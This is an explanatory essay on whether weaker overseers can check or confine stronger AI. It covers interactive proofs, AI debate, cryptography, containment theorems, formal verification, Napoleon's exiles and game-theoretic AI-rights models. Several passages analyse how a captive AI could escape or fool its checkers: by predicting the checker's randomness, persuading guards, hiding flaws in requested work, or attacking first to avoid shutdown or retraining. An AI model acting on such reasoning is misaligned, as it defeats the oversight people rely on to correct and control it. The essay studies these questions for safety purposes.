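A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. This is easy to judge with four dots. For example, three lines in a row make a different graph from three lines that meet at one dot. But 20 dots can be renamed in more than two billion billion ways, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

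Suppose a prover of unlimited ability claims that two large graphs, A and B, are different. The checker cannot tell by looking. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that she can still test the claim:

1. She tosses a coin in secret and takes graph A for heads or B for tails.
2. She renames the dots of that graph at random.
3. She shows the prover the result and asks which graph she started from.
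4. She repeats this with a new toss and a new shuffle, and rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and the prover can always tell which. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B. A lying prover then has to guess, so the checker catches it half the time. The probability that the prover guesses correctly in 20 rounds in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

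A host who cannot tell wines apart could test a wine expert in the same way. If the expert says that two bottles contain different wines, the host pours a glass from one of them behind a screen and asks which bottle it came from. If the expert is bluffing and the wines are the same, a finer palate would not help, because there would be no difference to taste.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for the two properties such a test needs, completeness and soundness. The test is complete if an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, and sound if any cheating prover has at most a small probability of convincing her of a false one.

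### Checking a sum that nobody could add up

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that weak checkers can test far more than graphs. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, equates two classes of questions. IP is the class of questions that a checker with limited time and some coins to flip can settle by questioning a prover she doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. ("Limited" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) PSPACE includes questions such as which player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A computer might need longer than the age of the universe to answer one, but a checker could confirm the answer in a reasonable time by questioning a strong enough prover.

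The main idea, which Shamir took from earlier work by Carsten Lund and others, is to turn the question into a sum. Take the formula

f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy

and add up its values for the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. Suppose a prover claims that it is 10, and that the checker can't add up the four numbers herself.

She first asks for the subtotal as a formula in x alone. The correct formula is 5x + 2, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 2 + 7 = 9. She accepts only straight lines, because f is a straight line in x for any fixed y. To defend 10, the prover has to send a different line, such as 6x + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. She then picks a random whole number from 0 to 1,000 for x, say 7. The false line gives 44 and the correct one gives 37. The two lines meet only at 0, so the prover had a 1 in 1,001 chance that her choice would hide the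 lie.

The prover now has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) and f(7, 1) add up to 44. It sends another false line, 7 + 30y, and she picks another random number, say 3. At y = 3 the line gives 97. There is nothing left to add up, so she works out f(7, 3) herself and gets 76, which shows that the prover lied.

Each variable takes one round. A sum over 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of her own. If she picks her numbers from a billion possibilities and the formula is again a straight line in each variable, a liar escapes detection at most about once in ten million attempts.

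The method evaluates the formula at points like 7 and 3, which mean nothing in the original question. This works for arithmetic, but it is a serious limitation for AI, because many questions people want to ask an AI system depend on human judgement. An expert can say whether a company broke the law, but not what they would think if a piece of evidence were true to degree 7. Guan and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem does not "relativize", meaning that it can fail when a calculation relies on a black box such as a person or an outside database. They quote researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who think a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

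### Setting two strong provers against each other

Debate works better with human judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

For example, two systems might disagree about the total of a million invoices. The judge asks the first system for the total of each half. If the grand total is wrong, the total of at least one half must be wrong too, and the second system points out which. The judge then splits that half the same way. After about twenty splits, only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

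If the number of moves in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and the debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems that disagree about who is winning a position in Go. They can play the game out, and the judge needs to know only the rules. Irving and his co-authors warned that these arguments are "analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to manage all of PSPACE.

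The judge may not need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits, less than it takes to store six letters.

The original theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability, which no AI system has. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when two debaters have equal but limited ability. One of them breaks a false claim into a thousand steps in such a way that neither can find the false step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to pick a step at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees its objection fail.

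Later protocols have partly solved this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol that works with limited debaters when the answer comes from a step-by-step process that the judge would endorse. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents one that covers more questions, provided that small errors in the supporting claims would not change the conclusion. But its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the honest debater may need a different strategy for each opponent.

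*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions in October. In its main example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the published papers on it support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 support it. If most of them don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim.

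If the judge can't assess a single paper either, Alice has to break down the claim about that paper in the same way, and so on. With five layers, Bob reaches a false claim in about one debate in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching her. Checking everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims.

But suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false claim would then overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can point out that her argument is fragile, and she loses the debate even if she is right. This rule is sensible for arguments from a large body of evidence but bad for mathematical proofs, in which a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for the same questions if it treats human judgement as a black box.

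In all of these protocols the judge depends on one debater arguing for the truth. If both systems prefer the same lie, nobody tells the judge which half of the invoices to look at. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a checker can sometimes manage with a single untrusted prover. The method works for robust calculations, in which changing a small share of the human judgements would not change the result. If changing 1% of the judgements can never change the result, a false result must rest on more than 1% false judgements. A checker who samples 500 judgements at random then has a less than 1% chance of missing all the false ones.

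The checker also has to make sure that the prover settles its answers before it receives her questions, or it will tailor each answer to the ones before. Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols need considerably more work from the checker than debate does. Guan and colleagues found a way that takes less work, which is possible because the prover is a computer program. The checker saves a copy of the prover's state and asks a question, then restores the copy before asking the next, so the prover has no memory of the earlier questions.

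Guan and colleagues tested this on calculations that called a program for recognising handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The checker needed to call it only about 76 times. The checker's other work also took time, so the method was faster than doing the whole calculation only when the calculation made more than about seven million calls. For the largest calculation, it took about an eighth of the time. They stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

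### Secrets and shortcuts

Cryptography lets a weaker party keep a secret from a stronger one. Tossing a coin 128 times produces a 128-bit key, one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer making 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A computer a billion times faster would still need about 10,000 years.

A superintelligence would presumably look for a shortcut instead of guessing. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut. Epoch AI's *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)* describes one of the problems cryptographers rely on. An attacker gets two points on a curve and has to find how many times to add the first to itself to reach the second. Cryptographers assume this is hard because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method.

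AI has begun to cast doubt on such assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that nobody had yet independently verified the proofs, and that the proofs would not directly break existing encryption. Guan and colleagues cite another result, also under review, that would give a faster attack on elliptic curves if the claims are right. A cipher that rests on an unproved assumption is therefore a much less certain defence against a superintelligence than it appears from the key-search figure.

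One kind of cipher needs no such assumption. Suppose two people toss a coin together in private, and later one of them has to send the other a yes or a no. She sends the true answer if the coin came up heads and the opposite if it came up tails. Anyone who intercepts the message is equally likely to see a yes whichever answer is true, so they learn nothing about the answer. A longer message needs one toss for each bit, and the pair must keep the tosses secret and never use one twice. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this "one-time pad" is perfectly secret, even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

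### No program can check every program

The best-known mathematical argument against control starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose one program could do this correctly for every program and input. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, for example running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The prediction is wrong either way, so no perfect predictor can exist. Alan Turing published a proof of this kind in 1936.

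Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use Turing's result to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will harm people. Suppose such a harm-checker existed. Take any program T with any input, and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on its input, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T stops, harm people.

The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it never reaches the second step. So the harm-checker's verdict would also reveal whether T stops. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

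Alfonseca and colleagues then apply this to a superintelligence. They assume that it can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input and has at least one action that harms people. They define containment as blocking the superintelligence when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. They conclude that no program can do this. They add that Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, also rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

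The proof about harm-checkers is correct, but it applies only to a single method that must work for every possible program. Some programs are easy to check. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and even Yampolskiy makes an exception for noughts and crosses.

People can sometimes solve particular cases of a problem that no program can solve in general, as an example from the paper shows. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many marks as possible on a tape before it stops. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016 that about 40 machines with five states behaved unusually, and that nobody had proved whether they ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished classifying all of the roughly 63 trillion five-state machines and confirmed the result with proof-checking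 software. At least one six-state machine still poses a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Their definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the containment program must allow everything harmless. A more cautious gatekeeper could block every program that comes without a proof of harmlessness. The theorem implies that it would block some harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. An airport could likewise refuse every bag that its scanners can't see into, which would turn away some harmless bags but keep out any bomb hidden in one.

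The stronger party can do most of such a gatekeeper's work by supplying a proof. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed "proof-carrying code", in which whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys certain rules. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding it.

### Proof about one program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that formal proof works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way would be useless against epidemics or climate change.

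Formal proof covers more than it did in 2016. Lean (2026) reports that an AI system translated zlib, a data compression library, into the Lean language and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing any file within a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. The proof applies to every such file, whereas testing a million files could still miss one that fails.

Compression is an unusually convenient case because everyone agrees on what it should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups that hope to verify much of the world's software this way. He notes that somebody must first formally specify how each application should behave, and that even verified applications may behave in ways their designers did not expect.

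It is much harder to prove things about a large neural network than about zlib, since nobody wrote the network's behaviour down step by step. Engineers have a better chance of proving something about the ordinary software around it. For example, they might prove that a valve's controller never opens the valve without two valid signatures, whatever the network sends it. They would not have to predict what the network will decide. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence has a harmful action available, and the controller removes one such action.

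The program that checks the proof also has to be reliable. In Lean, this program is a small piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The groups that certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis used several checkers. According to Mint, two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

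In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, announced that he had used AI to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that the proof checker Lean had accepted the disproof. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar then realised his method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement. Lean's developers fixed the bug the day they received a report of it. In their notes on the bug, they warn that one malicious proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in an independent checker. Agreement between two checkers is therefore good evidence against an accidental error, but weaker evidence against a prover that is trying to fool both.

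### Too few responses

The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, also seems to count against the weaker party. Ashby studied regulators, such as thermostats, that are meant to keep something steady despite outside disturbances. He argued that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances.

Suppose a chemical tank can drift above its target temperature by 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 degrees. Its cooler has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 20 or 40 degrees. The table shows the best the operator can do without letting the tank get too cold.

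| Drift above target | Best cooler setting | Degrees left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |

Six disturbances and three responses leave two possible temperatures. A cleverer operator couldn't reduce this to one, but a cooler with six suitable settings could. In general, if a regulator has R responses to D disturbances, and any one response gives a different result for each disturbance, then

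number of possible results ≥ D / R

By this formula, if a superintelligence could make a thousand different moves and its overseers had ten responses, there would be at least a hundred different results. Some of those would probably be unacceptable.

The formula holds only if each response gives different results for different disturbances. The cooler meets this condition because it lowers every temperature by the same amount, but a drain doesn't. When the operator drains the tank, it ends up empty however hot it was. Similarly, a working off switch can end many different plans in the same way. Ashby's law is therefore a serious obstacle for overseers who want to steer a superintelligence through everything it might do, but a much smaller one for overseers who are willing to shut it down. However, shutting it down also ends any useful work it was doing, just as draining the tank gets rid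 of the chemicals.

### What the theorems need

People can use the results that favour the weaker party only if they state exactly what they want to check. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can check each step of the proof, but experts have to confirm that the code states the right problem. They could here because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for well over a century. People have no such statement of what makes an AI system's plan for a power grid safe. They could ask for a proof that the voltage stays within certain limits, but the plan might cause some other harm they hadn't thought to rule out.

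Many of the results also need randomness that the stronger party can't see or predict. Lean's kernel is an exception, since it checks every step and uses no randomness. In the test with the two graphs, a lying prover that can only guess has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds. If it can predict the checker's coin 90% of the time, perhaps because it has worked out how her computer generates the tosses, it survives 12% of the time. If it can see the tosses on her screen, it always survives.

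Finally, the theorem applies only if the parties have no contact beyond what it describes. The prover in the graph test may say only "A" or "B". A real AI system might have access to the checker's computer, or to a colleague of hers who saw the coin. It might also talk to her, and AI systems can already out-argue professional persuaders. If a lying prover convinces her that three rounds are enough, its chance of fooling her rises from less than one in a million to one in eight.

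## Traps laid in advance

The checker with the secret coin doesn't have to be clever while the prover is answering, because she fixed the rules of the test before it began. A jailer or a lawmaker can use the same advantage. The ensnarement question is whether a weaker party, acting first, can create a situation that the stronger party cannot or will not leave.

A trap of confinement holds a party that wants to leave but cannot. In a trap of interest, the stronger party can leave but gains more by staying. For example, a surgeon might be able to move abroad, but she would lose her pension and her patients.

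A single condition covers both kinds of trap. Let S be the value to the stronger party of staying, F the value of being free, C the value of trying to leave and failing, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it weighs these correctly, it stays when

S ≥ pF + (1 − p)C

Suppose a captive values freedom at 100, a failed escape at 0 and staying at 20. It will stay as long as its chance of escaping is at most 20%. Confinement lowers that chance, and giving the captive an interest in staying raises the value of staying. Threats of punishment lower the value of a failed escape, but they have no effect on a captive that already expects the worst. If staying is worth no more to the captive than failing, it will try to leave even with a 1% chance of success.

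The condition has to hold for as long as the builder needs the trap. A captive that becomes more capable may raise p, and a builder who stops keeping his promises lowers S.

### The argument for confinement

The argument that a weaker party can confine a stronger one runs like this:

1. The builder acts first.
2. The builder chooses the surroundings.
3. Once the trap has closed, nobody has to win a contest of wits.
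4. The builder can arrange a warning that comes before any damage.
5. Therefore a less intelligent builder can hold a more intelligent captive.

Acting first gives the builder of a trap time. A locksmith can spend two years on a safe that a burglar first sees on the night of the break-in. But the builder can block only the escape routes she can imagine, and she may miss strange ones. In August 1815 Napoleon was on a British warship off Plymouth, waiting for the government to send him overseas. A man facing a libel case got a court order summoning Napoleon as a witness. If he had served it on Admiral Keith, the fleet's commander, the government might have had to bring Napoleon ashore, where lawyers could have challenged his detention. Keith spent a day fleeing from the man by boat. The following April, Parliament passed an Act "for the more effectually detaining" Napoleon.

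A builder can sometimes block escape routes without listing them by removing something every route requires, such as a boat or a cipher key.

The builder of a trap can choose surroundings where the captive's talents count for little. *Hunting Superintelligence*, a short newsletter post from The Fight to Spread Life, gives the example of *Epomis* beetle larvae, which ambush and eat frogs although a frog has perhaps fifteen times as many neurons. The post also points out that short encounters favour the simpler animal, but the more intelligent one gains the advantage with time. This puts jailers at a disadvantage because a prison, unlike an ambush, has to hold for years, and the captive can spend all of them studying it. In the Second World War the Germans used Colditz Castle to hold Allied officers who kept escaping from other camps, yet about thirty of its prisoners got home. Others built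 a glider behind a false wall in the attic, but the war ended before they could fly it.

Suppose a captive has a 2% chance each year of finding a way out of a trap. The trap then has a 90% chance of lasting five years. But if the captive's chance depends on how much thinking it does, and it thinks a hundred times as fast as its guards, it does 500 years' worth of thinking in those five years. The chance that the trap lasts falls to about 1 in 24,000. Thinking fast helps much less if the captive also has to try things out, because it has to wait for the results.

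A clever captive who can't get past a wall can still try to persuade the people who bring the food, repair the wall and decide who may visit. Keith reportedly said that if Napoleon had got an interview with the Prince Regent, the two would have been the best of friends within half an hour. AI systems have already changed people's opinions more than elite debaters could, so this objection applies even without superintelligence. The builder can reduce the danger by limiting what any single guard can give away.

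A warning helps most against a captive that learns by trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the guards notice each failure with probability d, after which they close the gap for good. The chance that the captive ever gets out is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If each escape attempt has a 5% chance of success and nobody ever notices a failure, a captive that keeps trying eventually gets out. If the guards notice half the failures and prevent any further attempts once they notice one, its chance of ever escaping drops to under 10%. But a more intelligent captive could plan quietly until an attempt was 90% likely to succeed, which would give it about a 95% chance of escaping the same guards.

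The warning may not come if the captive does its damage through work that people have asked for. A prisoner kept for his work needs some channel to the outside world. An imprisoned engineer who designs bridges affects everyone who drives over them, and a flaw hidden in a drawing would not set off an alarm. His captors can ask for less work or check more of it, but then they get less from him. A captive is much easier to confine when its captors want nothing from it.

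### Napoleon on two islands

Napoleon's two exiles allow an unusually direct comparison because the captive was the same man both times. In April 1814 the powers that had defeated him made him sovereign of Elba, an island off Tuscany. He left on his ship on 26 February 1815 and landed near Cannes on 1 March. By 20 March he was in Paris and King Louis XVIII had fled. After Waterloo that June, the British took him to St Helena in the South Atlantic, where he stayed until he died.

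| | Elba, 1814–15 | St Helena, 1815–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 10 km from Italy and three days' sail from France | Almost 2,000 km from Africa and about ten weeks' sail from England |
| Guards | None with the power to stop him, and he had his own soldiers | A garrison of 1,500 to 2,000, with more troops on Ascension Island |
| Outside supporters | An army full of his veterans, a few days away | Sympathisers in Europe and the United States, months away |
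| What his captors had learned | Very little, so they relied on a treaty | That he would come back if he could |
| Outcome | He left after ten months | He died there after five and a half years |

Elba was partly a trap that relied on Napoleon's interest in staying. The treaty let him keep the title of emperor and promised him two million francs a year from the French government, but France never paid. His wife and son did not join him, and he heard rumours that the Allies might move him somewhere more remote. Staying became less attractive, while his chances in France improved. According to a book digitised by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019), the failures of Louis XVIII's government convinced Napoleon that he had only to land in France for his fortunes to recover. On 7 March, soldiers sent to stop him near Grenoble joined him, and his return to power lasted about three months.

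It is doubtful whether paying him would have been enough. Two million francs a year is a good pension, but the alternative was France.

The British relied on confinement to hold Napoleon on St Helena. Leaving the island required a ship, and the cliffs left only three places where a ship could easily land people. Napoleon Guide puts the island's area at 122 square kilometres, half that of Elba, and mentions his complaint that he could not go riding without a British escort. According to History Hit's *Napoleon’s Exile In Saint Helena*, the garrison on Ascension, more than 1,000 km to the north-west, was there purely to guard against his escape.

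Nobody on the island had to be a better strategist than Napoleon. The governor, Sir Hudson Lowe, had a reputation for tactlessness, and Napoleon despised him. *Hudson Lowe*, a biographical article, notes that the two men met only about half a dozen times and that instructions from Lord Bathurst, a minister in London, left the governor little discretion. This frustrated Lowe, but it was a good defence against persuasion. Even if Napoleon had charmed him, Lowe could have given him little, and London took months to receive and answer a request to change the rules. Warnings also helped. When news arrived that Bonapartists in the United States were planning rescue expeditions, Lowe tightened the regulations in October 1816 and posted more sentries.

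Some of the guards were still a weakness. Barry O'Meara, the British naval surgeon who looked after Napoleon, took his patient's side, and Lowe had to dismiss him in 1818. Napoleon's companions found people to smuggle out uncensored letters.

The comparison can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the British changed everything at once. The distance alone might have been enough to hold Napoleon. The trap also only had to work until he died at 51, and it would have had to work for much longer against a captive that did not age.

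Napoleon's captors had a second chance because they survived his escape from Elba, which led to Waterloo, where roughly 50,000 men were killed or wounded. Someone who fears a single irreversible escape by a superintelligence can accept everything about St Helena and reply that the British needed the failure on Elba to learn how to hold him.

The British also wanted no work from Napoleon, so they could isolate him almost completely. But he spent much of his time dictating his memories to companions. One of them, Emmanuel de Las Cases, published a book of their conversations in 1823 that became very popular and did much to revive Napoleon's reputation. In 1848 French voters elected Napoleon's nephew president, largely because of the family name, and four years later he made himself emperor.

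### Hanson's country of robots

Robin Hanson, who expects only modest losses from delegating to clever agents, also thinks people could live safely among them. His proposal is in effect a trap of interest, though he doesn't call it that. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says that most of his students, when asked what robots they would want in future, chose weak, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. Experts at a workshop he attended were happy with powerful robots as long as they had the right values.

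Hanson thinks both groups were looking for the wrong thing. Someone who has to emigrate wants a country where people will buy what she can offer, sell her what she needs and not rob her. She doesn't choose it because its people are stupid and sickly, or because they share her values. For the same reason, he argues, people should want capable, law-abiding robots that get what they want through trade, and it hardly matters what such robots want.

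Hanson expects this to work as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people. For the period after that, he compares humanity to a retiree choosing a country to live in, who has few skills to sell and so mainly needs neighbours who respect her property. He thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" and watch the strange new world as bystanders if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people.

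The weaker party acts first here too. People write property and contract law while they still run the courts. By the time the robots are stronger, they would rely on that law in their dealings with each other, and they would lose more by breaking it than they could gain by taking the property of a few pensioners.

In Hanson's argument, robots obey the law because they need it to protect them from one another. One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. The reader added that fair markets had existed only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, and that nothing would stop a single dominant AI.

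### A way out of a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a similar idea. They consider AI systems that have different goals from people, can predict what others will do, and are strong enough that they might win a fight but could also lose. They propose giving such systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can.

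At present an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company do so. The system can expect this, so it has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to attack before it does. Each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

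| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

You get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side ignores you, you get 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if it attacks, you get 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

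Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Promising not to shut it down is also unreliable. Suppose people make the AI work for them but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and people would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000 for themselves. Treating the AI better also leaves people with less, so it has reason to doubt that the good treatment will last.

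A contract not to attack would be worthless because, if either side broke it, there would be no court left to sue in.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting both sides make small deals that a court can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Each deal is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but they can trade again the next day if neither attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so a side that expects at least that many more deals does better to keep trading than to attack.

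Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would only mean that more deals were needed. But more deals can't always make up for it. Suppose each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, perhaps because of a war or a change in the law. The expected total is then 3 × 1,000 = 3,000, and allowing more deals can't raise it. Trade is worth more than attack only if the chance that trade ends is below 1 in 1,667 per deal. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein stress. In practice, the choice depends on how many years of trade the prize for a successful attack is worth, and whether both sides expect trade to last that long.

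They acknowledge that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome. A side that expects an attack should still strike first, however profitable trade would be. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000), where V is what each side would get from trading indefinitely.

| Value of trade to each side (V) | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still better |
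|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 98% |

If trade is only slightly better than conquest, a little suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help by showing the AI that people intend to trade, much as a public rule lets five ministers know when to oppose a king. But their model treats humanity as a single player, and one frightened government could attack while everyone else was trading.

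There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence is mixed for countries. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though Britain was one of Germany's best customers, but a review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as the opposite.

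### When the weaker party has nothing left to sell

All these human traders had something the other side wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people run out of things to offer, but they think comparative advantage could delay this much longer than most people expect. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty needs a whole hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Betty is slower.

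In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its computers, so that it could spend its own resources on something it valued more. Unlike Alice, it wouldn't be short of time, because it could copy itself. It would more likely be short of chips or energy. If it were short of chips, people would be useful because they don't need AI chips to live.

An AI that is short of energy is dangerous to people. A person needs a little over 2 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, and farming that food takes additional energy. If a robot can do the person's job on 1 kilowatt-hour a day, the AI saves energy by replacing the person. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

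Comparative advantage guarantees some wage at which both sides gain from trade, but that wage may be too low to live on. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* notes that most horses "could not afford subsistence wages" once machines could do their work. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960.

The trouble could start well before people become useless. In the model, only future deals matter, because neither side can lose what it has already earned from trade. If both sides know that only 1,666 deals are left, those deals are worth 4,998, so attacking is the better choice. Each side can foresee this and has a reason to attack one deal earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Nobody is likely to know exactly when human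 work will lose its value, but people who saw that coming might also attack while they could still win.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human supervision, or to get better at tasks where people still have the advantage. Fines would work on a system with property, because it would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits could keep people useful for longer, but the systems might be better at hiding violations than regulators are at finding them.

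They concede that rights would make no difference if an AI system could easily defeat humanity and needed nothing from it: "We are dead either way." They also admit that rights could help a system grow that powerful, but argue that without rights a conflict would happen almost at once, so a delay is an improvement. That follows from the payoffs in their model, but anyone who thinks that people could have kept control without granting rights will see the delay as a chance for the AI to get stronger.

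Even if trade had lost its value, a war would still destroy resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both can gain by avoiding war and dividing the 20% it would destroy. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it can expect about 94% from fighting, so people can hope to keep at most 6% by agreement. As the AI's victory becomes more certain and the war less destructive, both people's share and the AI's reason to negotiate shrink towards zero.

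This leaves Hanson's pensioners, who have property but no useful skills. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts from the premise that taking a person's property is profitable if its value, less the cost of taking it, exceeds the value of anything she might produce with it. As AI improves, it can do more with her land and take it at lower cost, while what she can produce stays much the same. The AI's only reason to leave her alone would then be the damage that taking her property would do to the law.

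Human pensioners are better protected than that. They can vote, they have children who care about them, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day, whereas no AI system expects to become a human.

A society can rob outsiders without damaging its own law. In 1832 Georgia began giving Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. The same year, the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west, on a journey that killed thousands of them. The settlers went on buying, selling and inheriting the land under ordinary property law.

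## Experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger AI

Researchers can already put a weaker AI model in charge of a stronger one and measure how well it oversees it, although they will have to wait until robots surpass people to test whether Hanson's pensioners would keep their property. A school could similarly test whether twelve-year-olds can mark the work of eighteen-year-olds. A teacher who knows the right answers would count the mistakes that the young markers miss, then repeat the test with markers aged ten and eight.

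In these experiments, researchers choose tasks whose answers they know and hide those answers from the overseer, which may be a smaller model or a human who is not an expert. They record how often the overseer is right, then repeat the test with a weaker overseer or a stronger system. Most studies have tested only one or two gaps in ability, so it is hard to say how the results would change with a larger gap.

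### Guards and Houdinis

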